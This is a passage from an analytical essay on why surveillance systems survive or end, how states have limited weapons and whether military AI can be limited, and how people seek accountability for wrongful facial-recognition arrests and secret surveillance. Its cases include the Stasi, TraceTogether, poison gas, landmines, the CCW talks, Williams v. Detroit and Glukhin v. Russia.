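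The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which Hasina's government had persecuted, then came to power. On 9 April parliament passed its own version of the law by voice vote with no member opposed, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026). CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws* reports that eight human-rights organisations say this law removed many of the ordinance's rules on oversight and transparency but kept the broad interception powers.

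The home ministry was still buying equipment for the NTMC in May. A cabinet committee approved 95 crore taka for firewalls and other devices to expand the NTMC's system for blocking and filtering content, according to Prothom Alo's *Equipment worth Tk 95 crore is being bought for the NTMC* (2026, in Bengali). More than five months after the new government took office, the eight organisations saw little public sign of a wider review of surveillance, according to Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026).

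Phone data also remain badly protected. For Prothom Alo's *Personal security*, a journalist bought a government minister's call records in September 2026 and received them within hours. Three months of anyone's records cost 1,050 taka (about nine dollars). Twelve organisations can access the phone companies' databases, but the investigation did not establish whether the records came from any of them.

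### Covid-19 tracking

Many governments introduced tracking systems in 2020 that they promised to end after the pandemic. Norway shut down its first system after two months. Its Smittestopp app sent people's locations to a central database. In June 2020 the data protection authority warned that it would ban this, because infections were too rare and users too few to justify the intrusion. The public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Norway later introduced an app that stored records of encounters on people's phones.

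Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which phones or tokens had been near each other. A minister said in June 2020 that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents were taking part, another minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the criminal procedure code. They had already done so in a murder investigation. The earlier promise did not legally override the code. After public criticism, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The government closed the system in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

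In China, officials used a similar tool against protesters. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could not travel or enter public places. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province planned to demonstrate because the banks had frozen their savings. Officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, gave red codes to 1,317 of them. The Communist Party disciplined five officials, but only after the affair had caused national outrage. China stopped requiring the codes for most purposes in December 2022. Telecommunications companies said they would delete the data from the national travel app, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

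### What made an ending succeed?

| System | Legal authority | Machines | Data | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi | Ended in 1990 | Offices closed | Electronic records destroyed, most paper kept | Lower trust and incomes for decades |
| British cards of 1939 | Ended in 1952 | Few to remove | Passed to the health service | Unmeasured |
| British cards of 2006 | Ended in 2010 | Disks shredded | Register destroyed | Probably very small |
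| Dutch register | Under German control from 1940 | Card files in daily use | Partly destroyed, too late | Helped the occupiers find Jews |
| Afghan biometrics | Old government gone | Some scanners captured | Taliban access uncertain | People in hiding, some probably traced |
| Bangladesh's NTMC | Rewritten in 2026 | Expanded | No known deletion | Unmeasured |
| Norway's first app | Withdrawn in 2020 | Switched off | Deleted | Unmeasured |
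| TraceTogether | Narrowed, then ended | Switched off | Deleted, with one exception | Unmeasured |

Norway's first app and Britain's second card scheme were dismantled most completely. Both systems were new, had few users and stored their data centrally, where officials could find and destroy it. The more than 250 million pounds Britain had already spent did not save its scheme, because most of the cost of running it was still to come. This fits Pierson's argument that past spending protects a system only if the system already produces benefits.

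A regime's collapse does not reliably end its surveillance. The Stasi closed after East Germany's regime collapsed, but the Afghan and Bangladeshi systems passed to new rulers. Whether the new rulers have a use for the system seems to matter more. East Germany was about to join West Germany, which had its own police and intelligence services and did not need another 91,000 officers. Bangladesh's new government had no replacement for the NTMC and could now use it instead of being subjected to it.

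Eight famous cases can't show how common any of these outcomes is. Scholars know a lot about the Stasi because protesters saved its files, but an agency that burned its files or still operates in secret would leave little to study. Governments may also give up mainly the systems they value least. If so, the British and Norwegian cases are weak evidence about the chances of removing a system that the police use every day.

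### Why the older cases are a poor guide to AI

Copying the Stasi's 111 kilometres of paper files would have taken years, so whoever held its buildings held most of its data. Officials can copy a database of faces in hours and share it with other agencies, and a later government may not know how many copies exist. Shredding the disks worked in Britain because the register was small and hardly anyone had begun to use it.

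Trained models create a further difficulty, because training adjusts the numbers inside a model to fit the examples, and deleting the examples afterwards leaves those numbers unchanged. Software that has learned from police records to flag suspicious behaviour will keep flagging it after the records are gone. Regulators can order that the model be deleted too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. But such an order only works if the regulator can find every copy.

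AI also makes old archives more dangerous to keep. A Stasi officer had to search card indexes and then read the files, which limited how many people he could investigate. A language model could read a scanned archive and list everyone who had criticised the government or attended a certain church. Germany's decision to keep the paper files and destroy the electronic records made sense in 1990 because paper was slow to search. The same decision would offer less protection today.

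Rebuilding a surveillance system has also become much easier. The Stasi took almost forty years to reach its final size, but a government that has deleted its own face database can buy a licence like Argentina's.

Some modern systems may be easier to shut down than older ones because they run on remote servers that their host can disconnect. If the account of the Afghan payroll system is right, removing its servers protected far more people than collecting scanners in the last days before Kabul fell could have. But the host must want the shutdown and still control the servers, and a government running its own system at home will rarely meet both conditions.

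## Have states given up or limited earlier weapons, and can they limit military AI?

A state that gives up a weapon usually has to worry about enemies who keep theirs, whereas Norway could switch off its first Covid app without asking any other country to do the same. States have still limited several weapons, and the reasons some limits lasted and others collapsed are the best available guide to whether states could limit military AI.

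### What makes a limit last?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, made the broadest comparison of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. It includes a papal ban on crossbows, limits on submarines and air raids, and the missile treaties of the Cold War. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, such as how many weapons they built or how they used them, and as a failure if states signed a treaty and then ignored it. Many of the successes are partial or temporary.

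One explanation for why states have limited some weapons and not others is that limits depend on two conditions, desirability and feasibility. A limit's desirability depends on how states weigh the weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political stability. Its feasibility depends on whether there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, whether armies can comply in battle, whether states can check that others are complying, and how many states have to agree. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but they are so useful that the states that have them have mostly kept them.

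Complete bans on a weapon have lasted better than rules about how to use it. Between the world wars, for example, states agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target, so states abandoned the rule in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth found that it makes little or no difference whether an agreement is legally binding. States broke binding rules in both world wars, while an informal arrangement called the Australia Group has restricted exports of ingredients for chemical weapons since 1985. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does.

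The sample is small and includes only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete without any limits, so we can't use the sample to estimate how likely restraint is for a new weapon. They also judged each weapon's military value knowing whether the limits had held, and a weapon can seem less useful in hindsight because armies stopped using it. A fairer test would have experts rate each weapon from what people knew at the time, without telling them whether the ban held. I would use the two conditions to identify what can go wrong, not to predict the outcome.

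### Guns in Japan

Japan's abandonment of guns, the most famous case of a country giving up a weapon, may be partly a legend. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, required official permission for every order and approved very few. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin described this as a return to the sword that lasted about 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth largely follow his account and call Japan's policy one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever.

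Historians of Japan doubt that the country gave up guns. David Howell, for example, has written that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Regional lords kept guns in their arsenals, and both sides fired them during the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Japan seems instead to have stopped fighting wars, so nobody had much reason to buy or improve military guns.

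Even on Perrin's account, the peace mattered more than samurai culture. Japan had weak neighbours, and its government had defeated its rivals at home. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but dropped the rule twenty years later, when he went to war with France. Japan's restraint ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853 and found coastal cannon more than 200 years old. No major military power today is as safe from its rivals as Japan was then.

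### Poison gas

In 1899, states meeting in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the agreement covered only projectiles. Britain released gas from canisters a few months later, and before long both sides were firing gas shells, openly breaking the agreement. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1 per cent of the dead.

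The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, though many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used any in battle. By then the generals knew that gas was unlikely to win a battle and that the enemy would reply in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and storage, and gave inspectors the right to check. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023.

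The limits on chemical weapons have been a success, but they have mainly protected people whose armies could retaliate. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it against China, which had no gas of its own. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps. Assad used it against Syrian civilians both before and after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit that rests on fear of retaliation does little for people facing their own government, because they usually can't retaliate. The convention also lets police use tear gas on rioters but bars soldiers from using it as a weapon of war.

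### South Africa's nuclear bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart, and the country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme in March 1993.

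South Africa's nuclear bombs had lost most of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union no longer seemed a threat, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. Some analysts suspect that it also did not want a government elected by the Black majority to inherit the weapons. A ruler who expects to lose power has a reason to destroy whatever a successor could use, which may help explain why some other governments dismantle their systems late or never.

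International inspectors could check South Africa's claim that it had dismantled its nuclear bombs because the bombs were made with uranium, which can be weighed. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, then compared the result with the amount in storage. They could not check everything, because the government had shredded most of the bomb designs and policy papers before the announcement. Destroying the designs made the bombs harder to rebuild, but the loss of the policy papers also made it harder to hold anyone to account for the programme.

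### Blinding lasers

States banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely, by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could blind people, and the US Army cancelled one of its own laser weapons that month. No army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on a large scale since.

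The protocol on blinding lasers is weak evidence that armies would agree to ban autonomous weapons, though campaigners against these weapons often cite it because it came early. Armies gave up very little under the protocol, and would lose much more by giving up autonomous weapons. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so soldiers can still use lasers to aim, measure distances or dazzle an enemy temporarily. The protocol also defines the weapon by its purpose. Scharre and Lamberth think that early bans work better this way, because technical details soon become outdated.

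### Landmines and the states that left

An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it explodes under whoever steps on it and no person chooses the victim. Negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had produced only partial limits on these mines, so in 1997 Canada and other governments agreed on a complete ban outside the CCW. More than 160 states joined the resulting Mine Ban Treaty and destroyed over 55 million stored mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

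Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and they said the military threat had grown. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The legal basis is doubtful, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

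The departures show that restraint can be reversed. They fit the theory well, because the military value of mines rose for these countries and the enemy they feared had never accepted the ban. The departing states are also a small share of the members. The ban at least made reversal slow. A state has to give six months' notice, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so it has to buy or make new ones. By contrast, a state that gave up autonomous targeting might be able to restore it with a software update.

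### Does military AI meet the conditions?

Military AI does badly on most of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. It has obvious military value because it reduces the need for staff and lets drones reach their targets despite jamming. It is less visibly horrible than gas or blinding lasers, because a bomb causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. The objections concern errors and whether a machine should choose targets at all. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned of a very high risk that such systems will misidentify targets because they do not understand context as people do.

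It is also hard to define what a limit on military AI would cover. "No gas" is easy to understand, but Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Armies use AI to schedule repairs and translate documents, and nobody is trying to ban those uses. The narrower category of autonomous weapons has problems too. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that many military drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

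People disagree about whether armies already use autonomous weapons. Activists say that armies have deployed drones that strike targets independently in a few cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), while experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them without human approval. It fits the usual definition, but it isn't what most people who worry about killer robots have in mind.

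Many countries would have to join an agreement to limit military AI, because civilian companies and universities develop the same image recognition that a weapon needs. Each government also fears that restraint will help a less scrupulous enemy. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026.

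Timing is the one condition that might have favoured a limit, because a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it and officers have built careers around it. But governments are reluctant to give up a weapon when they do not yet know how useful it will be, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Drones that steer themselves to a target are quickly moving past this early stage.

### How could anyone check?

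A missile that needs a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. Scharre and Lamberth discuss four possible answers.

- Inspectors could examine the software. They might visit a base on Monday and confirm that every drone waits for a person's approval, and on Tuesday a technician could send out an update that removes this step. Continuous monitoring or tamper-proof hardware might solve the problem, but neither is ready.
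- States could limit things that are visible from outside. For example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of trying to find out which ones carried nuclear warheads. Scharre and Lamberth suggested the drone ban in 2022, before small drones became one of the main weapons in Ukraine, and it is hard to imagine an army accepting it now.
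- An agreement could regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another country's ships. This could work well at sea in peacetime, when each side can watch the other. It would not help much in battle, where a drone that picks its own target may fly exactly like one under remote control.
- Governments could restrict the advanced chips that large AI systems need, since only a few companies can make them. This might slow a rival's intelligence analysis, but a small drone can recognise a vehicle with a cheap computer. Export controls also give the rival a reason to build its own chip factories.

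Inspections also carry a security risk for most weapons, because a state that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal where to attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this risk an important obstacle to arms control, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The risk is probably worse for software, because an inspector who understands how a system recognises a tank may also work out how to fool the system.

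Verification matters because fear of retaliation deters cheating only if the other side is likely to notice it. In an example with invented numbers, two rivals agree to do without a weapon for ten years. Compared with keeping the agreement, a state that cheats gains 3 points a year until its rival notices. After that, both have the weapon and each loses 1 point a year. If the cheating stays hidden for *T* years, the cheating state's total gain is 3*T* − (10 − *T*), or 4*T* − 10, so the state benefits if *T* is more than two and a half years. A rival with satellites would probably notice a new class of warship before then, but it could miss a change in software for the whole decade.

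Checking individual attacks may be more practical. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that an army should keep a record of each attack, including the evidence that a person had approved it. The army would calculate a short code from the record and give only the code to an international body. The body could not learn anything about the attack from the code, but any later change to the record would produce a different code, so the army could not secretly alter the record before an investigation.

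This proposal seems more promising to me than inspecting software, because it would produce evidence that a court or commission could use after a strike. But an army could leave an attack out of the records, and a record of approval would not show that the officer had thought about the decision. Someone would also need the power to demand the records.

### American policy

A government can also limit its own weapons without an agreement with other states. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The Pentagon's February 2026 agreement with OpenAI still cited the 2023 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

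The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define "appropriate", and it does not ban autonomous weapons. Nor does it require a person to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. An officer who decides to send an autonomous weapon into a certain area for a certain time may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody knows in advance what it will hit.

US policy limits autonomous weapons mainly through review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, whether the system works reliably in realistic conditions and whether its use would comply with the law of war. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review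 for an urgent military need.

These reviews could stop a badly designed weapon, but they provide little accountability because the Pentagon judges its own plans. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires it to report any change to Congress within 30 days. A 2024 law also requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Members of Congress can question a change, but they would have to pass a law or withhold money to reverse it.

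The United States has resisted new international limits. In late 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 166 to 5 for a resolution on military AI, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American officials argue that existing international law is enough.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

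Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2021 its five-yearly review conference failed to agree on new rules, notably because of Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International UK. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. The member states responded a month later by giving a group of experts until 2026 to work on the subject, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* by Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign for a ban.

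The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. The report set out elements of possible rules but did not settle whether they should be binding. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, said the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026).

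The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference's Swiss chair proposed allowing two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Britain, France and Germany were willing to negotiate but wanted to leave the legal form open, which may explain why some reports list France and Germany as supporters of binding rules and others list them as opponents.

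Counts of the treaty's supporters also vary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists 76 countries that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. The first figure includes states that want a treaty eventually but had not pressed for negotiations to start, and states that could not vote in Geneva. By either count, supporters far outnumbered opponents, but this was not enough to start negotiations under the consensus rule.

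Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva by demanding that observers, such as the European Union, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but said the American delegates were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. A Russian diplomat had already told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations cared most about human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

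States ended the conference on 21 November by agreeing "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop it and will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

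The new mandate is a small step forward, because the experts can now write the rules instead of listing what rules might contain. But states must agree by consensus on both the content and the legal form, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026. Armies will also have two more years in which to become dependent on the weapons.

If Scharre and Lamberth are right about legal status, people may be paying too much attention to whether an agreement is binding. A voluntary rule that the major powers understood and followed would do more good than a treaty they ignored. The current voluntary guidelines would probably fail because they are vague rather than because they are voluntary. A rival can't tell from a promise of "appropriate" human judgement what to expect or when to complain. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer. Both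 Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want one, along with restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

### What a new protocol could leave out

Even a strong protocol might miss the most common uses of military AI. If it covered only autonomous weapons, it would not apply to decision-support systems such as Maven, no matter how little time an officer spends on each target. According to Arms Control Association (2026), a separate meeting in Geneva in 2026 considered a binding ban on AI in targeting systems and weaker measures such as sharing information, but reached no consensus.

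The CCW also applies only to armed conflict, and its amended text excludes riots and similar disturbances inside a country. States could give a new protocol a wider scope. Otherwise, a government could accept the protocol and still use autonomous weapons against protesters, though human-rights law would still apply to such an attack. These talks are therefore unlikely to do much about rulers who no longer need loyal soldiers, unless a ban on production or sales makes the weapons harder to get.

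### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for this on the day the conference ended. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had said that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that one year would be enough. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, according to Bot Mutiny.

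The UN General Assembly is one possible forum, because it decides by vote and no single country can block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC. Not all of them would join a strict treaty, since voting for a resolution commits them to little. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* notes that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have also called for regulation.

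One objection to limits on military AI is that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth use, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon do not join. For example, 122 states voted for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

The history of landmines suggests that a treaty can influence states that haven't joined it. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it almost completely stopped using them after 1991. In 2024 it sent some to Ukraine, so the treaty's influence weakened when the mines seemed useful again. Autonomous weapons are probably more valuable to a major power than mines, so I expect a treaty on them would influence such a power even less. It would have more effect on medium-sized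 countries that have not yet bought the weapons, and on companies that want to sell to those countries.

A few powers could also make a deal among themselves, which is easier than getting many states to agree. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check what the other's command system does, but the promise is clear, and both have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. According to Bot Mutiny, American officials said that Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. A similar promise about drones would be much harder to keep, because an army whose signals are being jammed gains an immediate advantage by letting its drones operate without human control.

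## Who answers when AI surveillance is misused or wrong?

Governments are still debating rules for autonomous weapons, but many rules for surveillance already exist. In most democracies, police need evidence to arrest someone and usually need a judge's permission to listen to calls. When someone breaks these rules, an attempt to hold them to account can still fail at any of the three stages in Bovens's model, which are explanation, judgement and consequences.

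### A face match in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters, wrongly suspecting him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. According to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024), the state police had used facial recognition software to compare a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs, and the software flagged his driver's licence photo. Such software looks for the nearest match, so it can flag someone even when the database has no photo of the culprit.

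Detectives did not check where Williams had been at the time of the theft, or show his photo to anyone who had seen the thief in person. They showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and she chose Williams. His lawsuit alleged that a detective then misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights organisation that represented him.

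A photo line-up is weak confirmation of a facial recognition match, even when the witness saw the crime. The software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit, and police then add photos of people who resemble that person rather than the culprit. A witness looking for the closest face may therefore repeat the software's mistake, as the ACLU argued in a later case that Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes.

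Williams learned why the police had suspected him partly because a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong. He sued in 2021. The city settled in June 2024 and paid him 300,000 dollars without admitting liability. The main terms are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024):

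- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a face match alone or a match plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a line-up after a match unless they have an independent reason to suspect the person, and only an eyewitness may view it.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match before investigators receive it.
- The department had to audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 and tell prosecutors about arrests and warrants that rested on a match without independent evidence.

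Detroit's policy also limits searches to violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so a theft like the one in 2018 would no longer qualify. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the agreement and the city may not weaken the new protections.

Williams therefore got an explanation and some consequences, but because he settled, no court decided whether the police had violated his rights. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that he also did not get what he wanted most, an end to police use of the technology. Publicity seems to have helped as much as the lawsuit. The ACLU of Michigan reports that Detroit announced policy changes in 2023 after news spread that its police had arrested a woman, eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. Settlement talks began the following month.

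The agreement binds only Detroit. Less than two years later, police arrested Jalil Richardson over the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, after face recognition software rated him an 85 per cent match. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. The only other investigative step Reason magazine could identify was a photo line-up. Richardson was held for 86 days and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

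By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after false facial recognition matches. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* rightly treats this tally as a count of known cases, not a national estimate. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked them. No one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to arrests. New claims keep appearing. In September 2026 a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over a false match, alleging that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

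### When the target cannot get an explanation

Even a defendant who knows about a face match may be unable to examine it. In 2018 a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police had identified with face recognition, although prosecutors had not given him the other faces the software suggested. Those faces could have helped him argue that the police had the wrong man. In 2023, however, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga information about how the software worked and how often it made mistakes. Vendors may call such information a trade secret, which is a reasonable ground for keeping it from competitors, but a judge can let the defence examine it under a confidentiality order.

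People the state watches but does not arrest usually learn even less, and officials who break the rules have little reason to fear complaints from people who never find out. In 2020 the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked his country's communications-privacy authority whether anyone was monitoring his phone. In March 2021 parliament barred the authority from telling people about national-security surveillance, even after it had ended. The authority later told Koukakis only that it had found no violation of the law. He learned more in 2022, when researchers found traces of spyware on his phone and reporters published documents about his surveillance.

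### Buying data without a warrant

American agencies can buy some location data instead of asking a judge for it. Many phone apps record their users' locations and share them with advertising companies, along with the phone's ID number. Data brokers collect these records and sell access to them. The records usually don't include names, but it is easy to identify the owner of a phone that is at one address every night and one office every weekday. Record-linking software can do this for huge numbers of phones.

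In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. To get a warrant, an officer has to persuade a judge that there is good reason to suspect a crime. Government lawyers have argued that this rule covers data the state compels a company to hand over, not data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden. Under this reading, an agency can buy location data without a warrant and search the movements of people it doesn't suspect of a crime.

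The warrant rule exists because the police can arrest people and a marketing firm can't, although the agencies have a point that it would be odd to forbid the police to buy data that a marketing firm or a foreign government can buy. Buying the data makes each later stage of accountability less likely, since no judge sees a request and the person rarely learns of the search. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to close this gap, but the Senate did not vote on it.

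### Courts that will not hear the case

To bring a case in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Suspecting surveillance is not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who spoke to people abroad challenged Section 702. They argued that the government was likely to intercept their conversations and that they were already spending money to avoid this, for example by flying abroad to meet clients.

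The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by five votes to four. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on five assumptions. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get approval from the special court that supervises such surveillance, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and intercept the plaintiffs' own communications among them. Even if each step were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be 59 per cent. The majority also held that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

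The standing requirement sensibly prevents people from challenging a policy in court just because they dislike it. For secret surveillance, though, it requires them to prove something only the government knows. The government told the justices that surveillance would not escape review, because prosecutors would notify defendants when they used evidence from it. Later in 2013 it emerged that prosecutors had not been doing this, and they began sending notices that autumn.

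Plaintiffs with better evidence can still lose because of the *state-secrets privilege*, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss a case that can't proceed fairly without that evidence. In 2021 an appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of standing to continue its case against the National Security Agency. But the court ruled that the case had to be dismissed because the agency could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023. Neither *Clapper* nor the Wikimedia decision settled whether the surveillance was lawful.

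### A ruling that Russia ignored

The European Court of Human Rights was more willing to judge secret surveillance in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures on social media, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 280 euros, for holding a demonstration without notifying the authorities.

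Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because their records did not mention it and Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges inferred its use from how quickly the police had found him and from the government's failure to deny it. They found that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, and ordered it to pay him 9,800 euros in damages.

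The inference is a practical answer to the problem in *Clapper*, because a government that keeps the records should not win merely because the other side lacks them. The inference can be wrong, since a government may have good reasons to stay silent. In Glukhin's case, accountability failed at enforcement. Russia had left the European human-rights convention in September 2022, after declaring in a law that June that it would not carry out the court's newer judgments. The court can still rule on what Russia did before leaving, but it has no police and relies on governments to obey.

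### WhatsApp against NSO Group

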